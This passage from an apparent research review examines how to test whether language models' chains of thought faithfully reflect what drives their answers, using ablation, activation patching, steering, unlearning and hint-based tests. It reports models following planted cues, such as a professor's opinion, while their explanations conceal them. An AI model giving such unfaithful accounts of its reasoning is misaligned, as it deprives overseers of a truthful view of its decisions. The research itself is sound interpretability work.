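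ROME and ablation both change a weight matrix by adding a column times a row. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) points out that its own matrix edits resemble ROME's in this way. *Steer2Edit* (2026) proves that a rank-one edit which changes a component's output only along a direction r must have the form λrkᵀ, where λ is a number and the row kᵀ determines which inputs trigger the change. Removing r is an edit of this form, because (I − rrᵀ)W = W − r(rᵀW). Unlike ROME's row, which responds mainly to one subject, such as "magnets", ablation's row rᵀW responds to any input that would have made the component write r.

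### From probing to removal

Researchers used removal to study language models before they applied it to explanations. Finding a property with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed the property and looked for a change in behaviour. Its co-authors included Jacovi and Goldberg, whose definition of faithfulness this field uses.

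To remove a property such as part of speech, they trained a linear classifier to predict it from the activations, removed the direction the classifier had used, and repeated this with new classifiers. For n perpendicular directions the result is

h′ = (I − r₁r₁ᵀ − … − rₙrₙᵀ)h

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes each projection as flattening the activations in the directions it removes. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reports that repeated projection makes random changes to the activations as well as removing the target, and that mean projection and LEACE are more precise. An edit can therefore do unintended damage even without gradient training.

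### Removing what two answers have in common

In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply ablation to chains of thought to test whether the concepts active when a model answers after reasoning also support its direct answer. They find these concepts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

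The model answers each question twice, once directly and once with its reasoning in the prompt. Wang and colleagues take the stream at the position where the model is about to answer, list the features active in each run, and keep those active in both. They then subtract the shared features from the stream of the direct run:

h′ = h − D(a ⊙ m)

Δp = P(y | h) − P(y | h′)

Here a lists the strength of each feature, m is 1 for shared features and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and D turns features back into a stream vector. Δp is the drop in the probability of the original answer y. The subtraction depends on the prompt and affects one layer at a time, so it is not a fixed weight edit.

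The study tests Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) and Qwen3 (1.7B and 8B) on four datasets. Like FUR, it uses only questions on which the two answers agree. One control removes random features that were active only in the direct run. Another also removes features from that group, but chooses them so that the total change to the stream is about as large as when the shared features are removed. Each cell below gives the average Δp for shared, random and size-matched features.

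| Model | ARC-Easy (science) | GSM8K (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.37 / 0.20 / 0.17 | 0.04 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.80 / 0.19 / 0.07 | 0.16 / 0.06 / 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.92 / 0.18 / 0.14 | 0.17 / 0.10 / 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.48 / 0.09 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.02 / 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.81 / 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.12 / 0.04 / 0.03 |

For Llama, the control effects are about half the size of the real effect, although Wang and colleagues describe the control effects as close to zero. In 12 of the 20 pairings of model and dataset, there were also too few unshared features for the control to remove as many features as the real test did. For Llama on ARC-Easy, for example, an average of 13.5 features were shared and only 5.2 were active in the direct run alone. On GSM8K, where every model except Llama had enough unshared features, removing the shared ones still did 1.8 to 7 times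 as much damage as removing random ones. This is better evidence that the shared features matter, although the effects are much smaller.

A large Δp can also mean that the ablation broke the model's ability to answer. On ARC-Easy, the probability Qwen3-8B gave its original answer fell by 0.92, to at most 0.08, far below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. Δp doesn't show whether the lost probability went to another option or to words that aren't answers.

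The shared features need not be the stated reasons, either. The magnet question would probably activate a feature for magnetism in both runs because it contains the word "magnet". Removing that feature could lower the probability of the paperclip whether the model had relied on the composition of steel or on a learned association between magnets and paperclips. Some shared features are even more generic. When Wang and colleagues left in place the features that appeared in over 90% of questions, the effect stayed the same for both Qwen models, but for Llama it fell by 70% on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

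They also checked whether the shared features only encode the answer letter. Sparing the features that a lone letter activates barely changed the results. But a model that has just read "B" may be in a different state from one that is about to write "B", so this check could miss features that prepare the answer.

Overlap between the two runs was a poor guide to causal effect. The researchers split the questions at the median on both measures. If overlap were uninformative, 50% of the high-overlap questions would have an above-median Δp. The actual figure was 54%, so the ratio of actual to expected, called *lift*, was 1.08. Activation similarity alone therefore reveals little about what drove the answer.

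Some causally important features did not appear in the written reasoning. When Gemma-2-9B answered a question about Chinese folk art, for example, its shared features included one for Chinese names in Latin letters and another for exam-style text translated from Chinese. Few readers would expect an explanation to mention these. An unstated feature is evidence of an unfaithful explanation only if it could count as a reason, and automatically generated labels are a weak basis for deciding that.

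In a small comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Δp correlated with FUR at 0.25. The published confidence interval suggests a sample of about 100 questions, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.43. We should expect the two measures to disagree somewhat, since FUR removes the content of a sentence while Δp removes whatever the two runs share. Δp is much faster, taking about 15 seconds per measurement compared with 25 minutes per question for FUR.

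### Patching the states behind an explanation

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024) had already used activation patching to compare answers with explanations. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, they adapted the tracing experiment that Meng and colleagues had used to locate facts. They changed a few words of a question so that the model's answer changed, then restored one internal state at a time from the original run and recorded how far this brought back the original answer. Repeating this for every token and layer gave a map of the states that mattered to the answer, and a second map showed which states mattered to the explanation the model wrote afterwards. Their score is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern.

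They replaced words because adding noise, as Meng and colleagues had done, can push a model into states that no ordinary text produces. On a task with two possible answers, noise made a small Gemma-2 model rate both answers about equally, whereas replacing words made it switch to the other answer. Restoring a state after adding noise may therefore only repair the damage from the noise.

Six Gemma-2 models scored between −0.06 and 0.51 on three tasks, and the instruction-tuned version scored higher than the base version in all nine comparisons. But the score measures consistency, so Parcalabescu and Frank's objection to text-based tests still applies. For example, the model's internal state at "steel" could affect the answer through an association with magnets but affect the explanation through steel's composition. The two maps would then match even though the explanation was wrong.

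Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patch the reasoning itself. They run a model with and without a chain of thought, then copy states from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning tokens. If the answer depends on those positions, its log-probability should fall. As a placebo, they patch the same number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, which serves the same purpose as the control edits for unlearning. Their CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

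CMI = max(0, d − c) / (d + c)

where d is the fall after patching the reasoning and c the fall after the placebo. If d is 0.6 and c is 0.2, the index is 0.5. The researchers set it to zero when both falls are tiny, and they keep the denominator above a minimum.

On StrategyQA, scores averaged over all layers were low for every model. The highest was 0.123, for a Phi model that routes each token through a few specialised subnetworks. A small Phi-4 model trained for reasoning scored 0.082, compared with 0.0065 for the much larger standard Phi-4. Qwen3-8B scored 0.0014 and Qwen3-4B scored zero. The researchers call such near-zero results "bypass regimes", in which a model writes plausible reasoning that hardly affects its answer.

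They also explain why a near-zero score doesn't prove this. Attention can copy information from the reasoning to other tokens in early layers. Patching the reasoning tokens after that has no effect, even though the model has used them. Averaging over layers can hide this use, since a model might read its reasoning in only three of 36 layers. The comparisons between models are also weak. The individual model profiles cover only 20 questions, and because the index cannot fall below zero, chance variation can only raise the average. The index measures dependence on the written text, so it concerns contextual faithfulness, even though the researchers intervene inside the model.

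### Does the cause reach the explanation?

When a model's explanation omits a cause, the computation that produced the explanation may not have used that cause, or may have used it without naming it. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tried to distinguish these cases using a known cause. Each question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded the answer was a particular option, which was always wrong. With this sentence added, three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations attributed the answer to the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

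Eftekharizadeh then fixed the answer at the cued option, asked the model why it had chosen it, and edited the state that the model had been in when it answered. One edit erased the component along a direction v that encoded which option the expert had named:

h′ = h − v(vᵀh)

This is the projection from the two-dimensional example, applied at one layer and one token. Another edit replaced that component with the value it would have had if the expert had named a different wrong option. The outcome measured was the shift in the model's next-word probabilities at the start of its explanation, scaled so that 1 is the shift caused by changing the expert's sentence itself.

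The directions identified the cue very well, accounting for 94% to 97% of the variation in held-out data, but using them to edit the model had almost no effect. The largest shift, from erasing the direction in Llama-3.2-3B, was 0.0028, or 0.28% of the natural shift. This still exceeded the shift from a random direction with similar statistics, which many studies would report as a positive result. But Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction with the same procedure after scrambling the labels that said which option the expert had named. Erasing this meaningless direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the shift.

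A patching experiment in the same study failed in a similar way. Copying states from the answering run into the explaining run moved the outcome by 0.194, while copying them from a run in which the expert had named another option moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting states from another run, regardless of which cue they carried.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the study's test for one type of edit, with a shift of 0.00047. However, the real edits changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one, even though all the directions had length 1. Projection removes the part of the activations that lies along a direction, and that part is larger for some directions than for others. Eftekharizadeh therefore recommends measuring the size of the edit each intervention makes.

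The study rightly concludes only that it has not established access to the cue. Another reason for caution is that the expert's sentence was still in the prompt while the model explained itself, so the model could have read it again through attention. Changing that sentence must have shifted the explanation's first word somewhat, because the scale uses that shift as its unit. The experiments therefore address the narrower question of whether the explanation draws on the state behind the answer. In the magnet example, a model might reread "steel paperclip" when asked for its reasons and work out an explanation without using anything that had led to its choice.

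### Steering a model to mention its cue

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, looked for steering vectors that make a model acknowledge a cue in its reasoning. They used four cues that pointed to wrong options, including an opinion from a Stanford professor and an unethical insider tip.

They built vectors in four ways. The first took the difference in average activations between reasoning that mentioned the cue and reasoning that did not. The second took the same difference using sentences written from templates. The third and fourth searched directly for a vector that made certain text more likely. For the third, that text acknowledged the specific cue, and for the fourth, it was a general resolution to consider any hints in the problem. All four worked about equally well, and a vector built for one cue generally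 worked as well on another.

The effect of steering depended much more on the model and the questions. Steering had little effect on Gemma-3 4B and small, mixed effects on Qwen-3.5 9B that varied by cue. It raised Gemma-3 12B's acknowledgment of the professor by 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on a set of reasoning tasks and 6 on difficult science questions.

This increase is hard to interpret. The vector may have made the model more likely to mention a cue it was already using. It may have drawn attention to the cue and made the model use it more, so that the new explanation is accurate only because steering changed what caused the answer. Or the model may have mentioned a cue that had no influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how often the model chose the cued option, which they count as using the cue. The table shows the results for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, with the professor's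 opinion as the cue.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the cued option | 32% | 35% |
| Mentioned the cue | 62% | 89% |
| Did not mention the cue, among answers that chose the cued option | 31% | 5% |

Steering raised the share of questions on which the model mentioned the cue by 27 points. The model chose the cued option only slightly more often, so greater use of the cue cannot explain most of that increase. The share of all questions on which it both chose the cued option and mentioned the cue rose from about 22% to 33%, which accounts for 11 of the 27 points. The other 16 came from questions on which it chose something else. The vector seems to make the model talk about the cue whether or not it follows it, so only part of the increase supports Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that steering reduces hidden use.

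A model can honestly mention a cue and reject it, but this pattern fits a vector for "discuss the hints" at least as well as one for "state your real reasons". Individual answers could also change while the overall rate stays stable, if the cue gains influence on some questions and loses it on others. It would help to also run every question without the cue, under the same steering, and compare the answers one by one.

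Researchers can also use steering to plant a known cause and test whether a model reports it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey adds the activation pattern for a concept to the stream and asks the model about its internal state, a technique called *concept injection*. A related study, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), tells the model that the researcher will inject a thought on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects one and what it is about. The other half are control trials, which show how often a model reports a thought that isn't there.

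Lindsey concludes that models have at least a limited, functional form of introspective awareness. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, since superseded, did best of the models studied. Controls are essential because a vector for "bread" makes that word more likely in almost any reply, so naming the concept is weak evidence that the model detected it. It is more informative if the model reliably reports no injected concept on control trials. Detecting an injected concept is still different from explaining an answer, and Lindsey notes that the set-up is unlike anything in models' training or use. A closer test of explanations would inject "copper" while a model answers the magnet question, then check whether the model switches its answer to the coin and whether its explanation mentions what changed.

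### Unnatural activations, layers and strengths

Removing a direction sets its component to zero, which is not always neutral. If the component lies between 2 and 4 in all ordinary text, zero is an extreme value, and the model may respond to the strangeness of its own state. An alternative is to set the component to its average, μ:

h′ = (I − rrᵀ)h + μr

A weight edit can also hold the component along r at its average, μ. The researcher removes r from every matrix and bias that writes to the stream, then adds μr to every token's embedding. Nothing later in the network writes along r, so the component stays at μ. Using an average can still produce combinations of values that never occur naturally. Patching has a related problem, which Eftekharizadeh describes, citing Makelov and colleagues. Inserting part of a state can turn on a route to the answer that is otherwise inactive, so the researcher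 credits the inserted part with an effect it doesn't normally have.

Feature dictionaries also introduce errors. An autoencoder never reproduces the stream perfectly, so when Wang and colleagues subtract features, anything the dictionary doesn't capture remains. If the dictionary has no good feature for the composition of steel, Δp could be low even though the model relied on that fact. On Gemma-2-2B, using a dictionary four times as large, or one with fewer active features, gave Δp values that correlated with the originals at over 0.8. The ranking of examples is therefore fairly stable, but all the dictionaries could lack a good feature for the same concept. Later layers can also compensate for a removed feature through self-repair.

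The choice of layer affects the results considerably. In Llama-3.1-8B, Δp differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues suggest reporting either the average over layers or the highest value, but the highest of about 30 values will be high partly by chance. Eftekharizadeh avoids this by choosing the layer before seeing any effects, based on how well the cue can be read from the activations. In at least three of the four models, this method chose layer 2 or 3, which is close to the cue's own words and perhaps far from where the model uses the cue. Nguyen and colleagues also chose layers with a probe, and they consider this a weakness because every probe fitted its training data perfectly. The chosen layers differed between datasets, so some of the differences in results between datasets may be due to the layer.

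Steering also has a strength setting. Nguyen and colleagues tried three strengths and found similar effects at all of them for Gemma-3 12B, but only a marginal overall effect at the highest for Qwen-3.5 9B. At the middle strength, steering made 2% to 3% more of the reasoning incoherent on average. A vector that is too weak changes nothing, and one that is too strong can make a model say almost anything, so testing a single strength is as uninformative as testing a single learning rate in FUR. A researcher could choose the layer and strength using half of the questions, then test them on the other half and compare the results with those from a scrambled-label direction scaled to change the activations by the same amount.

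## Do weight edits agree with tests that change only the text?

Most tests of a model's explanations change only the question or the written reasoning. These tests need far less computation than FUR, and most published claims that chains of thought are unfaithful are based on them. Researchers who have run both kinds of test on the same models have often found different results.

### What the text-based tests change

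*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) helped set the pattern for text-only tests. It put biasing features into prompts and found that models followed them without saying so in their reasoning. Tests now commonly use hints that point to a particular option, like the cues that Nguyen and colleagues used. If the hint makes the model switch to that option, the model's explanation counts as faithful only if it mentions the hint's influence.

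In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava describe a model that was asked what kind of electrical path a computer needs. It first answered "closed", because the path must be complete. When metadata in the prompt marked "open" as the answer, the model wrote that electricity needs an unobstructed path, so the path must be open. It did not mention the metadata.

Planting a hint lets the researcher know one cause of the answer. But the test covers only that cause, and only questions on which the model follows the hint. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that such tests rely on failures that disappear as models improve, so the tests reveal less and less about the strongest models.

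Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the reasoning instead. Their four tests would alter the magnet explanation as follows:

- Truncation cuts the chain off after "magnets attract iron" and asks for the answer.
- An inserted mistake turns step 2 into "steel is mostly copper".
- Filler text replaces the whole chain with dots.
- A paraphrase rewords the steps but keeps their meaning.

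A changed answer counts as a sign of faithfulness in the first three tests, and an unchanged answer does in the fourth.

A model that recalls the missing facts from its weights can fail the truncation, inserted-mistake and filler-text tests even if its explanation is faithful. This objection led to FUR. Truncation also counts a chain as unfaithful when the model settles on its answer early, even if the first step was decisive. If a model notices an inserted mistake and corrects it, its chain counts as unfaithful too. Filler text shows whether the model needed any written reasoning, but not which step it needed. The paraphrase test can catch a model that depends on exact wording, but a model that ignores its reasoning altogether gets a perfect score.

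Counting changed answers also misses changes in confidence. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt one step, cut off everything after it, and measure

NLDD = 100 · (m − m′) / |m|

where m is the correct answer's lead over the best wrong one when the chain is intact, and m′ is its lead after the corruption. On a set of logic puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B lost 84% of its lead and a DeepSeek coding model lost 21%. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the puzzles, yet its lead grew by 52.5% when the researchers corrupted its reasoning. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma's reasoning was a rationalisation after the fact. The answer evidently didn't need the correct text, but the corrupted chains were also shorter, and that alone may have made Gemma more confident. Nor does the result show whether the answer depended on the same facts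 in the weights.

Mayne and colleagues judge explanations by how much they help an outside observer. A second model sees a question, the first model's answer and a closely related question, and predicts how the first model will answer the related one. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

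where A₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanation and A₁ the accuracy with it. If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the score is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most questions described a person, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and the two descriptions in a pair differed in at most two features. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, giving 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women, and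 explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

An explanation can pass this test without describing what caused the model's answer. If a model says it chose the paperclip because steel is mostly iron, an observer will predict that it would also choose an iron nail over a copper one. A model that only associates magnets with nails would make the same choice. In Atkinson and colleagues' terms, the test measures a report's accuracy rather than its grounding.

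### Inserted mistakes and unlearned steps

Tutek and colleagues compared FUR with a test that inserts mistakes into the reasoning chain, using the same questions for both. GPT-4o mini rewrote each step to contain an error. In the question about Eminem and the Mathematical Olympiad, it changed "a skilled rapper" to "a talented mathematician". The tested model then read the altered chain and answered.

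The table averages their results over four datasets and gives the percentage of chains whose answer changed. The last column gives the corrected rates from Mitsuhashi and colleagues.

| Model | FUR | Inserted mistakes | FUR minus irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0 | 24.1 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.2 | 47.7 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4 | 33.6 | not measured |
| Phi-3-mini | 40.4 | 42.0 | not measured |

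FUR changed more answers than the mistakes test in 12 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset. In three of the other four, the two rates were within 2 percentage points of each other. In the fourth, Phi-3 on StrategyQA, FUR changed 22% of answers and the mistakes test changed 50%. FUR's edits were also weakest in that pairing. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text-based tests may underestimate faithfulness.

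The design favoured FUR in several ways. FUR gives each step five chances to flip the answer, while inserting a mistake gives it one. Inserting a mistake also leaves the rest of the chain intact. If step 2 now reads "steel is mostly copper" but step 3 still reads "the magnet will pick up the paperclip", the model can take its answer from step 3. The comparison also covers only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning, where corrupting the text should matter least.

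Subtracting the effect of irrelevant edits reverses the order. For Llama-3-8B, it leaves FUR at about 14%, below the 24% for inserted mistakes. But the 24% has not been corrected in the same way. A sentence with an error may change an answer just by being odd, so a fair control would put an error in an irrelevant sentence or reword the step without changing its meaning.

Results from Sun and colleagues give a rough idea of how large that correction might be. For Llama-3.1-8B, inserting a mistake lowered the probability of the original answer by an average of 0.097 on OpenBookQA and 0.446 on LogiQA. A paraphrase changed it by 0.014 and 0.157, which is 15% and 35% as much. If similar shares of the flips in the earlier study were accidental, the 24% would fall to about 16–20%, and the smaller Llama model's 48% to about 31–41%. FUR's rates for these two models are 18% and 40% under the alternative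 correction, which treats accidental and real flips as independent. On those assumptions, the two tests give similar rates.

I don't put much weight on that agreement. The estimate's baseline comes from another model and partly from another dataset, and an answer's probability can shift without the answer changing. The two tests could also find the same share of chains faithful but disagree about which ones. Still, the raw figures can't support the claim that text-based tests underestimate faithfulness, and the corrected figures can't support the opposite claim.

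### Explanations that leave out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava ran FUR on chains of thought that had already failed a hint test. They used two Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, and the hints were a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the explanation did not mention its influence in at least about 80% of cases. When the published counts are pooled, FUR still rated as faithful 76% of the chains it could test for Llama-3.2-3B, 77% for Llama-3-8B and 26% for Gemma. Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

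The figure for the 8B model is based on only 122 of its 2,503 hint-hiding chains. FUR couldn't test the rest, mainly because the hints made the model write empty or broken reasoning. The AI judge also found only 31% of the admissions that human annotators had found, although the results barely changed when the researchers kept only chains that never mentioned the hint's words.

The study had no irrelevant-step control, which it especially needed because the hinted option is always one the model rejected before seeing the hint. The model's preference for that option may therefore be weak, and almost any edit could return it to its first choice. On OpenBookQA, FUR flipped the 8B model's answer for 44% of ordinary chains in the original study, but for 19 of the 22 hint-hiding chains it could test (86%). Fragile answers would explain the higher rate at least as well as unusually faithful reasoning.

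The researchers also ran the filler test on the hint-hiding chains, and for both Llama models, fewer chains passed it than passed FUR. The two pass rates describe almost entirely different chains. FUR can test a chain only if the model gives the same answer without it, and the filler test fails a chain if the model gives the same answer when dots replace it. These conditions are nearly the same, and similar numbers of chains met them. For Gemma on StrategyQA, filler left the answer unchanged in 277 cases, and FUR could test 276. For Llama-3.2-3B across all datasets, the numbers were 443 and 400. A chain that passes FUR will therefore nearly always fail the filler test, so this disagreement doesn't mean that either test is wrong.

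To test whether models omit hints for lack of space, the researchers sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains admits the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for the Llama models. It hardly rose with the other two hints. The researchers interpret the increase as a sign that the chains are incomplete, but this measure can only go up as k grows. If each chain has a 10% chance of admitting the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, even though someone who reads a single chain still has a 90% chance of not being told.

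A further experiment measured how much the chain itself carries the hint's effect:

NIE = E[ p(x, c′) − p(x, c) ]

Here x is the question without the hint, c is the chain the model wrote without the hint, c′ is the chain it wrote with the hint, and p is the probability of the hinted answer. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the effect was reliably above zero for all three models, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The text of the chain therefore influenced the answer. But a rationalisation written to defend "open" would also raise p, so the result doesn't show that the chain describes what first led the model to that answer.

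Omission is different from unfaithfulness, so both tests can be right about the same chain. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours the copper coin. The model writes that magnets attract metals and that copper is a metal, and chooses the coin. Unlearning "magnets attract metals" might change its answer, which would show that the belief mattered, even though the professor's opinion mattered too. A reader of this explanation would wrongly expect the model to choose the coin without the professor's opinion. I think the omission is the more serious fault for anyone deciding whether to trust the answer, and FUR cannot detect it because no step mentions the professor.

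### Training for one kind of faithfulness and testing for the other

Scores on fixed chains show only whether two tests happen to agree. Sun and colleagues asked whether improving a model on one test also improves it on another. They sampled 40 chains per question from a model and scored them with one test. They then trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one, and scored the trained model on all the tests. They applied this framework, FaithMATE, to three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets. The parametric test was FUR, scored by the fraction of steps that flip the answer.

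Training on a text-based test raised the parametric score in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the parametric test raised text-based scores in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. The researchers conclude that parametric faithfulness is the more reliable target.

These counts amount to 83% in one direction and 85% in the other, which is hardly a difference. The 85% figure also leaves out one poor run, in which Llama-3.1-8B learned by imitation on LogiQA and four of its five text-based scores fell. The 48 cases behind the 83% figure include the same model, dataset and training method. If the omitted run is counted, parametric training succeeded in 48 of 60 cases, or 80%.

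The size of the gains supports the conclusion somewhat better. Parametric training achieved 83% of the gain that direct training achieved on the truncation test, and 86% on the filler-text test. Including the missing run lowers these figures to about 62% and 73%. In the other direction, training on filler text achieved 83% of the gain from direct parametric training on OpenBookQA, but training on inserted mistakes achieved only 21%. The amount of gain that transfers therefore depends a good deal on which text-based test is used.

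The transfer could also have happened because training made the models' answers less stable. A model whose answers change more easily after any disturbance will score higher on truncation, filler text and FUR alike. Paraphrase is the only corruption test that gives a higher score when the answer stays the same. After parametric training, counting the restored run, the truncation and filler scores each rose in 11 of 12 cases, while the paraphrase score rose in only 6, which is the pattern less stable answers would produce. Control edits before and after training could check for this, since a less stable model would also change its answers more often after irrelevant edits.

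A more direct measure of agreement is how often the tests rank the same chain highest. A text-based test and the parametric test did so in 15% to 25% of cases, whereas random choices from 40 chains would match 2.5% of the time. The tests evidently have something in common, but they usually rank different chains highest.

Text-based tests don't agree especially well with each other either. Training on one of the four corruption tests raised the score on another in 63% of cases on OpenBookQA and 71% on LogiQA. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. FUR therefore seems to agree with the text-based tests about as well as they agree with each other.

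### Patching a step towards a predicted answer

All of these comparisons count any change of answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) require a particular change, similar to the prediction that a model edited to believe that copper is magnetic will choose the coin. They intervened on activations rather than weights, so their study concerns the content of the written step, not stored knowledge.

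Their puzzles consist of invented words linked by facts of the form "the r of X is Y". The model has to follow two to six links and write down the word it reaches at each step. For every step, the researchers prepared a second version of the puzzle with one fact changed, so that the step gives a different word and the chain leads to a different, known answer. They ran the model on the second version and copied its activations at one layer for that step into the original run. The model then wrote the rest of its reasoning. The patch counted as a success only if the final answer matched that of the second version.

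For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of patches at layer 8 succeeded. Patching the same activations into a random position succeeded 11.3% of the time, and patching after the model had answered never succeeded. Patching the fact in the prompt itself, which served as a ceiling, succeeded 83% of the time. By layer 20 of 36, patching a step had no effect, presumably because the model had already used the information from that step.

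The researchers also made each change in the text by replacing the word in the written step, deleting everything after it and letting the model continue. This produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. In the 851 cases with both interventions, 111 answers changed as predicted only after the text edit and 14 only after the patch, so the text edit's success rate was 11.4 percentage points higher. The difference was 20.2 points for puzzles with two links and 6.6 points for those with six.

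The smaller Qwen3-1.7B had lower success rates, 54.8% for patches and 67.6% for text edits. Its patches succeeded 68% of the time at two links but only 30% at six, while the larger model's rate stayed between 75% and 79%. Only 120 of the smaller model's 250 runs were usable, compared with 224 for the larger one.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model uses its stated steps. Some of the gap probably comes from patches that only partly worked. After a patch at layer 8, the original word remains in the text and in the layers below, where later tokens can still access it. The ceiling result also suggests that patches can be incomplete, because the model can get an invented fact only from the prompt, yet patching that fact failed in 17% of cases. Text edits succeeded 5 points more often than even this ceiling. The researchers report no random control for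 the text edits, though an accidental change is unlikely to produce the predicted word.

### Too strict in one study, too lenient in the other

One study finds that text-based tests underestimate faithfulness, and another finds that they overestimate it. The table shows the four interventions behind these claims, with results for Llama-3-8B in the first two columns and Qwen3-4B in the last two.

| | FUR | Inserted mistakes | Text edits in puzzles | Patches in puzzles |
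|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | knowledge in the weights | one written step | one written step | activations at one step |
| Later steps | absent | left in place | rewritten by the model | rewritten by the model |
| Answer read | direct | after reasoning | after reasoning | after reasoning |
| What counts | any new answer, per chain | any new answer, per chain | the predicted answer, per step | the predicted answer, per step |
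| Baseline | 22% | none | none | 11% |
| Rate | 36% | 24% | 88% | 77% |

The two text-based tests differ by 64 points, far more than either differs from the test it is paired with. Much of that gap must come from the questions. A model answering school science questions can draw on what it already knows, and the comparison with FUR kept only questions that the model answered the same way without reasoning. In the puzzles, the facts exist only in the prompt, and a small model probably can't follow five or six links without writing them down, so changing a step changes nearly everything that follows. How the tests treat later steps adds to the gap, because a model that has to rewrite those steps can't simply read its old conclusion.

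The "underestimate" and "overestimate" claims also use different baselines. The first compares text edits with FUR before any correction for side effects. The second compares them with patches that miss some causes even when the cause is known. Neither baseline is the true rate of faithfulness, so the claims don't contradict each other, and neither gives a general correction for text-based tests.

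FUR can't resolve the disagreement on the invented puzzles, because the weights hold no knowledge of them to unlearn. A better experiment would use real facts and apply every intervention to the same questions, with the same predicted answer. For the magnet question, a researcher could separately edit the weights to encode the claim that magnets attract copper, write that claim into the reasoning, and patch in the activations for it. Each intervention would have its own control, and only a switch to the copper coin would count as an effect. The experiment should include both questions the model can answer directly and questions for which it needs written steps, to show how much of the disagreement comes from the questions.

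### Access, cost and what a result can support

The main practical argument for the text-based tests is that they take less time and money. Tutek and colleagues needed nearly 18 hours to run FUR on one dataset, while GPT-4o mini wrote the mistakes in 20 to 40 minutes, and the whole set cost about $5. The tested model still had to answer again, but the total time was probably under an hour.

Sun and colleagues timed each test on a single A100 graphics processor. Truncation and filler text took about 0.04 seconds per chain, inserted mistakes 3.9 seconds and paraphrases 5.4 seconds, while the parametric unlearning test took 20 minutes. For 230 chains, that is about 10 seconds for filler text, 15 minutes for mistakes and 77 hours for unlearning. Adding an irrelevant edit for every real one would roughly double the 77 hours.

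The tests also require different levels of access to the model. Anyone who can send prompts can plant hints or test whether explanations predict the model's answers, so Mayne and colleagues could study closed models. Tests that insert mistakes, truncate the reasoning, or replace it with filler text or a paraphrase require the model to continue from the altered reasoning, which a provider may not allow. Patching requires access to the model's activations, and unlearning requires access to its weights.

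| Test | What a clear result supports | What it leaves open | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The explanation omitted a cause that changed the answer | Whether the reasons it gave also mattered | prompts |
| Related questions | The explanation helps to predict the model's answers | Whether the stated reason caused the answer | prompts |
| Inserted mistake | The answer depends on what the written step says | Whether it depends on the same knowledge in the weights | editable reasoning |
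| Truncation or filler | The model needed the missing text | Which part of the text it needed | editable reasoning |
| Paraphrase | The answer depends on wording as well as meaning | Whether a stable answer used the reasoning at all | editable reasoning |
| Patch with a predicted answer | The content of the stated step feeds into the answer | Whether the model could have done without the text | activations |
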